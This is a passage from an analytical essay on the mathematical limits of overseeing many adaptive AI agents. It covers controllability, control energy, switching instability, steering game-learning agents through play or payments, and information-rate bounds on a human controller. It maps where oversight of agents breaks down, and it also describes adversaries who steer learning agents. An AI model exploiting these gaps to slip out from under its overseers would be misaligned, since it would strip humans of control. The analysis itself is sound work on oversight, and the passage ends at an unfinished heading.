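To hold several quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. A government with one tax might in theory bring a hundred prices to any hundred values at a single moment, but it could hold only one of them, or one combination such as their average, at a chosen value. The argument that people lose control because they have too few inputs is therefore correct if control means holding many things at chosen values, but it does not follow if control only means keeping the system stable.

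### Groups of identical agents

Structural controllability ignores exact coincidences between link strengths. That may be sensible for genes or power lines, but it is risky for AI agents, because many of them can be copies of one model with the same instructions. For example, when the regulator gives the two sellers a shared instruction, the wiring is structurally controllable, but the regulator has no control over the difference between the sellers because they respond in exactly the same way. It would gain some control if their responses differed even slightly.

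Control theorists have studied such coincidences in groups with leaders and followers. Each follower keeps moving towards its neighbours' values, while a leader ignores this rule and its value serves as the input. The network is fixed, and all links are mutual and equally strong. Tanner (2004) showed that controllability depends on how much and in which direction each follower moves in each mode. With a single leader, the group is uncontrollable if the movements of the leader's neighbours add up to zero in some mode, because the leader's pushes then cancel out.

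*Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, 2009) connected this condition to symmetry. A single leader cannot control the group if swapping some followers would leave the network and the leader's links unchanged. A ring with one leader is never controllable, since the followers on one side mirror those on the other. A line with the leader at one end is controllable. A group can also be uncontrollable without symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, the followers' network has no symmetry, but the leader still cannot control them because it is linked to every follower and pushes them all equally.

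The worst case is a group in which every member is linked to every other, where all but one must be leaders. Liu and colleagues found that dense networks are the easiest to control, but their theorem assumes that link strengths all differ, so more links give a controller more distinct routes to each member. This theorem assumes that the strengths are all equal, in which case more links make the members harder to tell apart.

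In these leader-follower groups, losing controllability does little harm. Followers move towards their neighbours, so the differences that the leader cannot control fade, and a leader that keeps its value fixed eventually brings everyone to that value. Identical contrarian agents are much harder to stabilise. In the example of the ten agents that each move halfway towards −1.4 times the sum of the other nine values, a shared instruction affects only their total. An input to one agent affects the total and the gap between that agent and the average of the rest, but the differences among the other nine still grow by 20% a step. To stabilise the group, a regulator needs separate inputs to nine of the ten agents, and in general to all but one, whereas one shared instruction is enough for ten or even a thousand imitating agents.

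In some groups, then, the number of inputs needed rises with every agent that joins. This happens only if the members are nearly identical and push away from one another. If the ten contrarian agents adapted at slightly different speeds, an input to one of them would again be enough in theory.

### How large the inputs must be

Suppose that seller 2 in the contrarian pair responds to the shared instruction at 90% of seller 1's strength. The pair now passes Kalman's test, but the instruction changes the difference between the sellers by only a tenth of its size. If the sellers start at (1, 0), the regulator must send −12 to close the gap between them in one step. This leaves both sellers 11.5 units below the reference price, an error that then dies away. If the regulator could push seller 1 alone, −1.2 would close the gap.

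*Control energy*, the sum of the squared inputs, measures this difficulty. It is 144 for the single instruction of −12. Spreading the correction over many steps lowers it to about 44, the minimum for any sequence of instructions that keeps the gap from growing.

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, derived general bounds on control energy. They use the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of inputs at every delay:

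W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …

with one term for each of the T steps available. The least energy that brings the system from zero to a target x is xᵀW⁻¹x. The eigenvalues of W are large in directions where the inputs have a strong effect and small where they have a weak one. For targets one unit away, the hardest takes an energy of 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of exactly zero means that the system is uncontrollable.

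Their simplest example is a chain in which each member passes on half of what it receives and the controller acts on the first. The chain is controllable at any length. But the signal is halved n − 1 times before it reaches the last of n members, so moving that member by one unit takes an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹ units, and the energy is the square of that, 4ⁿ⁻¹. That is about 260,000 for ten members and 270 billion for twenty.

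For stable networks in which influence is equally strong in both directions, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the worst-case energy is at least

(1 − λ²)/λ^(2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1))

where n is the number of members, m is the number on which the controller acts, λ is the factor by which the slowest mode shrinks per step, and ⌈n/m⌉ is n/m rounded up. With λ = 0.9 and 100 members, the bound is about 220 million for one control node and 1.3 for ten. So if m stays fixed while the network grows, the energy grows exponentially. To keep the energy below a fixed limit, m must grow in proportion to n. In a ring where each member averages its own value with those of its two neighbours, a limit of 1,000 requires control of at least 12% of the members.

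This is probably the best mathematical support for the worry that a few human inputs won't be enough for a growing population of agents. However, the bound applies to the hardest possible target. Pasqualetti and colleagues extend it to unstable networks by counting only the modes that fade, so the exponential effort comes from forcing the system into patterns it would quickly leave. An overseer who only has to restrain a few growing modes may not need that much effort. That depends on how strongly the inputs affect those modes, and the seller who responded at 90% shows that the effect may be weak.

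The same work also contains a more hopeful theorem, about networks divided into clusters. Every boundary member is a control node, and each cluster has its own control centre, which cancels the influences arriving from neighbouring clusters. If each cluster is stable and controllable by itself, the energy depends on the clusters and on how strongly they affect each other. If the links are also limited in strength and in number per member, the energy stays bounded however many clusters there are. The number of control nodes still grows with the network, but no single controller has to handle the whole network. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that their method plans most of the inputs in advance, so a real system would also need feedback to deal with noise and modelling errors. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) applies a related idea of locality to nonlinear systems,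 such as a power grid and the spread of epidemics by air travel, and gives algorithms for placing driver nodes in large networks.

In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tested whether such inputs can be computed in practice. They generated random networks in which every member had dynamics of its own, so a single input should in theory have sufficed. They calculated the least-energy inputs with ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, and counted a run as successful if the system ended within a millionth of a unit of its target. Every attempt failed when there were few driver nodes, the members that the controller acts on. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one when about 20% of the members were driver nodes. This jump was sharper in larger networks. More digits would help only a little in a large network, because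 the rounding problem worsens exponentially as driver nodes are removed.

These failures occurred in a system with known linear equations and no noise. A plan computed in advance for real agents would do worse, since nobody measures a market to 16 digits. Feedback can correct errors as they appear, but Cowan and colleagues note that when a system is almost uncontrollable, feedback based on estimates of its state leaves only a very small margin of stability. They note that the solution is often to add inputs or measurements.

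Sun and Motter also found that the path to a nearby target can be very long. Consider a firm's debt, which rises whenever the firm runs a deficit. A manager who controls only spending must bring the firm to a surplus to reduce the debt even slightly, because a smaller deficit still adds to it. Likewise, if a network member is drifting up and the controller does not act on it directly, then to lower it even slightly, the controller must move the rest of the system to a state where the drift reverses. In networks of 100 members with 15 driver nodes, the average path to a target a hundredth of a unit away was about 100,000 units long, a detour that an overseer of AI agents could hardly accept.

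Long paths also limit how far linear theory applies to nonlinear systems. Engineers often replace a nonlinear system with a linear approximation that is accurate near its present state, but a long path leaves that region. *Networkcontrology* (2015) concludes that steering results for a network with hypothetical linear dynamics are not informative about the real, nonlinear network, even if the wiring is identical. It makes an exception for control close to a resting point, which covers some stabilising tasks. It also addresses the disagreement over whether networks need one input or many, reporting that both versions of the model generally need many in numerical work.

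### Wiring that changes as the agents adapt

All these theorems assume that A is fixed, but adaptive agents change it. If the two imitating sellers learn to react against each other, c moves from 1.4 to −1.4. A regulator with one shared instruction could stabilise the pair before the change but not afterwards, even though the numbers of agents and inputs are the same.

Switching between arrangements can also destabilise a system that would be stable if it stayed in any one of them. Suppose that in one arrangement, seller 1's deviation from the reference price becomes twice seller 2's at each step, while seller 2 returns to the reference price. In the other, they swap roles. If either arrangement lasts for two steps, both sellers are back at the reference price. But if the arrangements alternate at every step, starting with the first and with seller 2 at a deviation of 1, the deviation passes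 back and forth between the sellers and doubles each time, reaching 1,024 after ten steps.

Eslami and Yu analyse this danger for a single AI agent that controls a physical system. They rank agents by what they may change while running, with each level including the ones before it:

| Level | What the agent may change while running | Type of system that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because its policy is fixed | Fixed |
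| 2 | Its own parameters and memory | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | Switched |
| 4 | How its components connect, for instance by adding a planner | Hybrid, with jumps in structure |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | Hybrid, with an objective that also evolves |

The GPT-4 pricing agents, which rewrote their own notes, were at least at level 2.

For an agent that both adapts and switches, Eslami and Yu prove that the physical system settles if the average time between switches is longer than

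ln ν/(γ − L·ρ)

Here γ is the rate at which deviations shrink when the agent changes nothing. The speed of adaptation is at most ρ, and L measures how much adaptation disturbs the system. At each switch, the measure of deviation may jump by a factor of up to ν. The theorem assumes that every strategy is stable by itself and that γ exceeds L·ρ. Faster adaptation makes the denominator smaller, so the agent must switch less often.

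A more general version adds up the effects of adaptation, changes of goal, delays, switches of strategy and changes of structure. The system is stable if the total stays below γ. Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with γ = 0.609. With slow adaptation, short delays and four seconds between switches, the total was 0.392 and the system settled. With fast adaptation, longer delays and 0.4 seconds between switches, the total was 5.27 and the system diverged. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system whose total exceeds γ may still be stable.

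An agent can enforce the waiting time with a rule like a thermostat's. It computes a score whose sign favours one strategy or the other, and it switches only when the score has passed zero by a margin h. If the score changes by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches.

This is useful for a designer who knows the constants, but Eslami and Yu acknowledge that they may be hard to estimate when the agent relies on a language model. With several agents, one may set the speed of adaptation and another the rate of switching, so neither can check by itself whether the total is within the budget. Eslami and Yu suggest that the agents share a budget or that a supervisor regulate them jointly, but leave the theory to future work.

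Switching between arrangements can also stabilize a system. Suppose one arrangement doubles seller 1's value at every step and cuts seller 2's to a tenth, while the other does the reverse. Under either arrangement alone, one seller's value would grow without limit, but alternating between them multiplies both values by 0.2 every two steps, so both shrink toward zero.

In *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks*, Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2016) found that a network can be much easier to steer when its connections change over time. They model a network as a series of snapshots, each with its own links and linear equations. The controller acts on the same driver nodes throughout and does not control when the links change.

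In the star, for example, the hub cannot steer the two leaves separately when both are always connected to it. But if the first leaf is connected in one snapshot and the second in the next, the controller can use the hub to set each in turn, so a single input controls all three members.

Li and colleagues compared changing networks with static ones that combined the links of successive snapshots. Their data covered conversations at a conference, contacts between ants, interactions between proteins, and traffic in an emulated wireless network. The changing version always became controllable after fewer snapshots. The changing conference network took 71 snapshots, or about 20 hours, while the static version needed 185. The advantage remained when they randomised the links or their order, although they say no theorem guarantees it.

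The energy savings were up to 274 orders of magnitude for the wireless network, which mainly shows that nobody could have steered the static version. Li and colleagues explain the savings by comparing them to sailing, where a crew that can wait for the wind to turn does not have to sail against it. In a follow-up, *Control energy scaling in temporal networks* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2017), they found that how the energy scales depends largely on the first and last snapshots, however many lie between them.

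Li and colleagues' result is consistent with Eslami and Yu's because Eslami and Yu ask whether a system settles under the agent's own decision rules, while Li and colleagues ask what the best possible inputs could achieve. To compute those inputs at the start, the controller has to know every later snapshot, and in their model the controller's actions don't affect which snapshots come. This model might suit a network whose connections follow a timetable. But adaptive agents change whom they respond to, and how, partly in reaction to the controller's inputs, so an overseer who waits for a favourable arrangement may prevent it from arising.

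## Theorems on steering agents that learn from play

A controller that knows adaptive agents' learning rule can calculate in advance how they will react to its inputs and use those reactions to steer them. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, worked out when one player in a game can steer the others this way. This player, the controller, can influence the other players, the learners, only through its own moves. It cannot change the payoffs or the learners' software.

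### One controller and one learner

The learners use follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a popular family of rules that need no information beyond the learner's own payoffs. A learner keeps a score for each of its n actions, which is the total payoff that the action would have earned so far. Let q be the list of probabilities with which the controller mixes its m actions. Let M be the table of the learner's payoffs, with a row for each of the learner's actions and a column for each of the controller's. The scores y then change at the rate

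y′ = M·q

and the learner plays the mix of actions x that maximises

x·y − h(x)

Here x·y is the payoff x would have earned in the past, and h is a penalty that keeps the learner from putting all its weight on the action with the highest score. One common choice of h gives multiplicative weights, the rule the drivers in the two-route game used. Each action's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its score, as it was for Galla and Farmer's players.

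Only the gaps between scores affect what the learner does. If every score rises by 5, the mix x stays the same. The state of a learner with n actions therefore has n − 1 dimensions.

A *neutralising strategy* is a mix of the controller's actions that gives all the learner's actions the same payoff. While the controller plays it, the scores of the learner's actions all change at the same rate, so the learner's behaviour does not change.

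Zhang, Du and Dong prove that two conditions on the game are necessary and sufficient for the controller to be able to move the learner between any two mixes that give every action some probability. The balance condition is that some neutralising strategy uses all of the controller's actions. The rank condition is that M has rank n − 1 after each column's average is subtracted from that column.

Each of the controller's actions pushes the score gaps in a fixed direction. If the rank condition fails, these directions do not span the whole state space, and some combination of the gaps never changes, as in the star network. If the balance condition fails, some weighted sum of the scores never falls, whatever the controller does. If both conditions hold, the controller can start from the balanced mix and play each action slightly more or less often, which lets it push the gaps in any direction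 and reverse any push.

The controller therefore needs at least as many actions as the learner. When the pushes of the controller's m actions can cancel out, they span at most m − 1 dimensions, and the rank condition requires n − 1 for a learner with n actions. For example, a seller who can only choose between two prices can't fully steer a rival that learns among three. This requirement is stricter than the one for linear networks, where one input could control many members because the members passed its effect on. A learner's scores don't affect each other, so every dimension needs an independent input.

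### Two versions of rock-paper-scissors

The learner's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors are:

| Learner plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Playing each action a third of the time is neutralising and uses all three actions. The rank is 2, as required, so the controller can steer the learner.

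Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1% and begins by playing each action a third of the time. The controller wants it to play rock half the time, and can achieve this by playing scissors for 46 rounds and then rock for 23. The rounds of scissors add 46 to the learner's score for rock and take 46 from its score for paper. The rounds of rock add 23 to paper and take 23 from scissors. Rock ends at 46 and the other two at −23, so rock leads by 69. Since exp(0.69) is about 2, the learner now plays rock twice as often as paper or scissors, which is half the time.

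To keep the learner playing rock, the controller has to play each of its actions equally often, which gains it nothing on average. It could win by playing paper, but every round of paper lowers the learner's score for rock. A controller that can steer a learner therefore can't necessarily exploit it.

Zhang, Du and Dong then change one payoff, so that the learner gets 3 instead of 0 when both players choose scissors. The rank is still 2, but the only neutralising strategy is now (2/3, 0, 1/3), which never uses paper. The balance condition fails, and the controller can't fully steer the learner.

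The reason is that rock's score relative to the average of the three scores never rises. It falls when the controller plays paper and stays the same when the controller plays rock or scissors. A learner that uses multiplicative weights and starts with equal probabilities will therefore never play rock more than a third of the time, whatever the controller does. Each time the controller plays paper, it also lowers that limit permanently, so a controller that experiments carelessly can lose options.

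Control fails when the payoff in that cell reaches 3. For any payoff between −3 and 3, some neutralising strategy uses all three actions. At 2.9 the controller can still steer the learner anywhere, but it can raise rock's relative score only a thirtieth as fast as in the ordinary game. The theorem doesn't reflect this difference in speed because it puts no bound on how long the steering takes.

### Three learners and two inputs

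With several learners, the state contains all their score gaps. If each learner's payoffs depend only on its own action and the controller's, the same reasoning applies as for one learner, and the controller needs one independent input per dimension. To steer a hundred such learners with two actions each, the controller would need 101 actions. If two of the learners have the same payoffs, no number of actions is enough, as with the two sellers under a shared instruction.

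The count can be much lower when the learners also affect each other. Zhang, Du and Dong show this with a game in which the controller has three actions, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. These sum to one, so there are two independent inputs, u₁ = q₁ − q₂ and u₂ = q₂ − q₃. Three learners choose between two actions each, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities of their first actions. The third learner's payoffs depend on what the other two do. With a squared penalty h, and while all probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the learners follow

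x₁′ = u₁

x₂′ = u₂

x₃′ = x₁·u₂ − x₂·u₁

Control theorists call this system the Brockett integrator. When both inputs are zero, nothing moves, so no constant input changes x₃ alone. But the controller can change x₃ by moving the other two learners around a loop. The table shows this for a square loop with sides of 0.1.

| Controller plays | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
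| Only action 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Actions 1 and 2 equally | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Actions 2 and 3 equally | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Only action 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The first two learners are back where they began, while the third has shifted by 0.02, twice the area of the square. Going round the loop the other way shifts the third learner by −0.02. Drivers use the same effect to parallel park, moving a car sideways, which it can't do directly, by alternating between driving and steering.

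A *Lie bracket* measures the net shift that such a loop produces. Input u₁ moves the state in the direction f₁ = (1, 0, −x₂), and u₂ moves it in the direction f₂ = (0, 1, x₁). The bracket [f₁, f₂] is the rate at which f₂ changes as the state moves along f₁, minus the rate at which f₁ changes as the state moves along f₂. Here it equals (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, −1) = (0, 0, 2). A small loop with sides of length s moves the state by about s² times the bracket, which gives the shift of 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. If each learner played only against the controller, the pushes on the scores would be the same in every state, and the bracket would be zero. So in this game, two inputs can control three dimensions only because the learners influence each other.

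The general theorem again has two conditions. First, the controller must have a strategy that uses all its actions and makes every learner indifferent among its own actions, whatever the other learners do. Second, the directions of the inputs, together with their brackets, brackets of brackets and so on, must span the whole state space at every point. The Brockett game meets both conditions with every form of FTRL that Zhang, Du and Dong consider, so control is sometimes possible with fewer inputs than state dimensions.

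However, it can make control very slow. If the first two learners must stay within a square with sides of 0.01, each loop shifts the third by only 0.0002. The controller then needs 100 loops to move it by 0.02, and moves the other two learners ten times as far in total as a single loop with sides of 0.1 would. Brackets of brackets are weaker still, since their effect shrinks with s³. Two inputs can reach at most three dimensions with simple brackets and five with brackets of brackets. To reach a hundred dimensions, they would need brackets that combine nine directions, whose effect shrinks with s⁹, which is a billionth when s is 0.1. Strong interactions between the learners could offset some of this weakness, but the pattern resembles the exponential growth of control energy in linear networks.

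### Learners that keep moving

In many games, no strategy the controller can play will stop all the learners from changing theirs. Zhang, Du and Dong cover one such case, in which the learners' strategies cycle when the controller plays all its actions equally often. The system is controllable if every path returns to its start and the inputs and their Lie brackets span every direction in the state space.

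In their example, two learners play matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The controller chooses among three payoff tables whose average is this game. If it mixes them equally, the learners' strategies cycle forever. A controller that can't push directly against this motion can let the cycle move the learners and correct their course along the way. Learners whose strategies would keep cycling can therefore still be fully controlled. Chaotic learning does not meet the theorem's condition because its paths do not close, so the theorem does not settle whether it can be controlled.

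These conditions for several learners are sufficient but not necessary, so a group that fails them may still be controllable. All the theorems assume that the controller knows every payoff and learning rule and that learning is continuous and free of noise. The controller has no fixed formula to plan with when an agent rewrites its own notes, as the GPT-4 pricing agents did.

A controller would normally use feedback, a rule that sets the inputs according to the current state. For the Brockett integrator, no continuous feedback rule can bring the system back to its target from every nearby state. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates this with a shopping cart that can roll forward and turn but can't slide sideways. If the cart stands directly beside its target, it has to turn left or right before it can roll there, and at some orientation the rule must jump from one choice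 to the other. Continuous feedback also fails in this way for any system that stands still without inputs and has fewer inputs than dimensions, provided the inputs push in independent directions at the target.

The controller can get around this by switching abruptly or by varying its inputs over time. *Exponential Stabilization of Nonholonomic Systems by means of Oscillating Controls* (2015) constructs oscillating inputs that bring the Brockett integrator to its target from any starting point. An overseer with too few inputs might therefore have to keep the other agents oscillating to correct one of them.

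### Steering with payments

A regulator is rarely a player in the market it oversees, but it may be able to pay or tax the players. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches a repeated game and pays players according to what they do. The paper assumes only that the players are no-regret learners, meaning that over time they do about as well as if they had always played their best single action. The mediator does not need to know their learning rules.

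In a stag hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 0.5 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and learners may settle on hare, which is worse for both. The mediator promises each hunter a small bonus α for hunting stag, plus 1 if the other hunts hare. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both learn to hunt it. Once they do, the mediator pays only the bonuses.

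The same scheme works for any equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, if the players move simultaneously and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Over T rounds with n players, each with a total regret of at most R, Zhang, Farina and colleagues set α = √(4nR/T) and prove that the average payment to a player is at most 2α. With two players and R = √T, this bound is 0.18 over a million rounds and 0.06 over a hundred million. The average payment tends to zero, but the total keeps growing, and they prove that no fixed total budget is always enough. No-regret learners may make an ever-growing number of mistakes, and a fixed sum can make a bad equilibrium unattractive for only a limited number of rounds.

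Adding agents is much less of a problem here than it was for the controller with two inputs. With R = √T, keeping the same bound with ten times as many players takes a hundred times as many rounds. But the mediator pays each player separately, so the number of inputs rises with the number of agents. The method also relies on the target being an equilibrium, since otherwise the mediator would have to keep paying substantial amounts. If the target requires players to randomise, the mediator may need to send them recommendations. In games with several successive moves, a mediator who sees only the moves players actually make can't always succeed with a fixed cap on the payment per round.

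### When the controller does not know the agents

The payment scheme requires the mediator to know the game, which regulators seldom do. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the paying party, called the principal, can also use payments to learn what the agents want. The principal chooses payments that keep the agent's total of payoff and payment as low as possible, while the agent learns to raise that total. If an agent gains 0.3 more from action A than from action B, the payments settle, on average, at 0.3 more for B than for A, so the principal learns the size of the agent's preference. Raising the payment for B until the agent switches would not work reliably, because a learner's behaviour also depends on past payments.

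Afterwards the principal can steer the agents, and in the long run its average result approaches the best that a principal who knew the game from the start could achieve. Learning the payoffs to precision ε takes a number of rounds polynomial in M/ε, where M is the number of possible combinations of actions. But M grows exponentially with the number of agents, and is about a trillion for forty agents with two actions each.

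Without payments, a controller that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can fall short of its goal. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers a controller that uses only its own moves and wants its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to one mix of actions while the learner responds optimally. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the controller uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps it below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The controller can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates, for example that a learner with two actions always shifts towards the better one.

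*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to test the opposite combination, in which the planner is given the payoffs but not the learning rule. The planner first makes small random changes to the incentives and fits a polynomial model to the agents' reactions. A handful of observations is enough because the model is required in advance to keep probabilities valid and to move agents towards actions with higher payoffs. The planner then uses the model to plan incentives a short way ahead, applies the first step, measures the agents again and makes a new plan.

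With four observations, the method led both players in a stag hunt to hunt stag. Across 100 starting points, the average final error in each player's probability of choosing stag was about 0.0002, compared with 0.66 for a neural network trained to be consistent with the same two facts. The method also brought a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors to its equilibrium after 11 observations, without a long-range forecast.

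These results are encouraging for small systems. All the games had two players with a fixed learning rule. In the chaotic game, the planner could change some payoffs by up to 1, as much as a player normally wins or loses in a round. Canyakmaz and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

### Finding the best plan

A controller who knows everything may still be unable to compute the best plan. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, study a controller that tries to maximise its own total reward over T rounds against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. They prove that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no efficient algorithm can always get within cT of the best possible total. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a power of T. P = NP would mean that a computer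 can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

The proof constructs games in which planning is as hard as a version of the travelling salesman problem: finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns whose distances are all 1 or 2. The controller's actions correspond to the roads between towns. Planning remains hard even if the learner adapts slowly, though it is easy if the learner never changes.

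*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of learners that rarely choose an action whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. The result also holds if the controller can mix its actions in every round. But planning is easy in zero-sum games. If the controller chooses its best response to the learner's current mix of actions in each round, its total payoff will fall short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret.

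This doesn't contradict the controllability theorems, which concern whether the controller can reach a given state. In rock-paper-scissors, a few lines of arithmetic produced a plan for doing that. The intractability result concerns maximizing total reward along the whole path, in the worst case over all games. The loss it implies may also be small. The travelling salesman theorem that Assos and colleagues rely on rules out efficient methods that always come within about 0.2% of the shortest trip, so a controller might still find a reasonably good plan efficiently. They also cite efficient methods for special cases, including games with two actions per player and learners with short memories.

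### Steering by an adversary

The theorems also apply when the controller is a rival or an attacker rather than an overseer. Zhang, Du and Dong mention a firm that manipulates its competitors' learning software to produce profitable prices, and a hostile node that causes congestion by steering how traffic is routed. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar describe their whole problem as exploiting a learner. Assos and colleagues cite a proof that, in repeated auctions, a seller can extract the full value of the goods from a buyer who uses a standard no-regret rule, which is more than it could get from a strategic buyer.

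Players can also use payments against each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), each player sends a no-regret agent into the game and may offer payments to the other players' agents. A game counts as stable only if no player gains by being the first to pay, whichever no-regret agents the players use.

Steering through play probably suits an adversary better than a regulator, because a large seller is already in the game and can steer through the prices it ordinarily sets. A designer could protect a learner by choosing its payoffs so that no neutralising strategy uses all of the other player's actions, as in the modified rock-paper-scissors game. But this would equally restrict a well-meaning controller who steers through play. An overseer who can pay the agents or rewrite their instructions would still have a means of control that other players may lack.

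## Limits set by a human controller's information and speed

An overseer with enough inputs still has to notice what the agents are doing, choose a response and carry it out in time. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, describes one limit on how well anyone can do this. Control theory describes another, based on how many bits of information a controller has to learn at each step.

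### Matching responses to disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published the *law of requisite variety* in 1956. Suppose agents push a market price up by 0, 1, 2 or 3 units each day. A regulator sees the push and either does nothing or cuts the price by 2. The table shows the resulting price relative to a reference price.

| Agents' push | Regulator does nothing | Regulator cuts by 2 |
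|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The regulator does best by cutting only after a push of 2 or 3, so that every day ends at 0 or 1. No plan can make every day end at 0, because each response leads to 0 after only one of the four pushes. To end every day at 0, the regulator would need to be able to cut by 0, 1, 2 or 3.

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states or responses, usually given as a logarithm in bits. Four pushes have a variety of 2 bits and two responses have 1 bit, which leaves at least 1 bit in the outcome. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the general rule as

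V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This rule holds if each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, as in both columns of the table. A binding price cap does not meet this condition because it gives the same price after every push, so a single response deals with all four. Steering may therefore take a much greater variety of responses than keeping a system within bounds or switching it off.

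Wang and colleagues apply the law to LLM agents that have to cope with a complicated environment. They require that

min(V(outputs), V(internal states)) ≥ V(environment)

Neither an agent nor a person overseeing agents can respond differently to two situations they can't tell apart, however many tools they have. For example, a regulator with all four cuts available gains nothing from the fourth if it can't tell a push of 2 from a push of 3.

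Chin and colleagues treat insufficient variety as one of the main ways to lose control. They distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A heating system that could warm a house in a blizzard lacks effective variety if its settings never let it run at full power. An agency that never uses its power to fine firms is similarly limited. A controller also needs timely information, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater is. They add that in social systems, variety that is sufficient now may become insufficient later. This is a particular problem with adaptive agents, which may learn behaviour that their overseers have no way to counter.

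If one agent has eight distinguishable behaviours, its variety is 3 bits, and a hundred such agents acting independently have 300 bits between them. *The CASE Framework* argues that human variety is fixed while the agents' variety grows combinatorially, so that unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". That is too strong as a general conclusion, because it assumes that overseers must distinguish every combination. Variety also doesn't always grow with the number of agents, since a hundred copies that always behave alike still have only 3 bits.

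### How much a controller must learn at each step

Suppose a mode grows by a factor of 1.5 each step, while random disturbances move it by up to 1 unit in either direction. At each step, the regulator learns only whether the deviation is positive or negative. If the deviation is between −4 and 4 and the regulator learns that it is positive, it must be between 0 and 4. It will grow to between 0 and 6, so the regulator pushes it down by 3, which leaves it between −3 and 3. The disturbance widens this range back to between −4 and 4. The regulator can therefore keep this mode within 4 units forever with one bit of information per step.

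One bit per step is not enough to control a mode that triples at every step, because one bit can only halve the range of possible values. A message that picks out one of M possibilities can divide the regulator's uncertainty by at most M, while growth multiplies it by the growth factor a. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that the smallest sufficient M is the first whole number above a, even if disturbances are occasionally huge. Their controller regularly checks whether the deviation has left its expected range and, if so, searches ever larger ranges until it finds the deviation.

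With several modes, growth multiplies the uncertainty by the product of their growth factors. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the resulting *data-rate theorem*, which they credit to Nair and Evans. To stabilise a linear system, the controller must receive more bits per step than

the sum of log₂|ηᵢ| over all unstable modes

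where ηᵢ is the growth factor of mode i. Modes that fade by themselves cost nothing. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, although the system must be stabilisable with the inputs available.

The controller needs at least 2.8 bits per step for the ten imitating sellers, whose only unstable mode is the total. It needs at least 4.9 for the ten contrarian sellers, because all ten of their modes are unstable. With a thousand sellers, the minimum is 9.5 bits for the imitators and 272 for the contrarians. Adding agents raises the minimum much more when it also adds unstable modes.

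If a group has 40 unstable modes that each grow by a factor of 1.5 a step, the controller needs 40 × log₂1.5, or about 23.4, bits a step, enough to identify one of about 11 million possibilities. The required rate is about 23.4 bits a second at one step a second, but only 0.39 bits a second at one step a minute.

These are minimum rates for keeping deviations from growing without limit, and the deviations can still be large. With one bit per step and the same disturbances, a mode that grows by a factor of 1.9 can deviate by up to 20 units, compared with 4 units for a factor of 1.5.

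The theorem also assumes that every message is correct. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if messages can contain errors, an average rate that would otherwise suffice is not enough, because uncertainty can accumulate during a run of errors. If no coding method can eliminate errors, very large deviations remain more likely than under a bell curve. The second part of that work finds that each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

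Learning agents are rarely linear. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same sum gives the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at a resting point, if the growth factors come from its linear approximation there. Bringing the system back from far away is a different problem, so a rate that is enough to hold the agents at the resting point may not be enough to return them to it.

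### How much a person can handle

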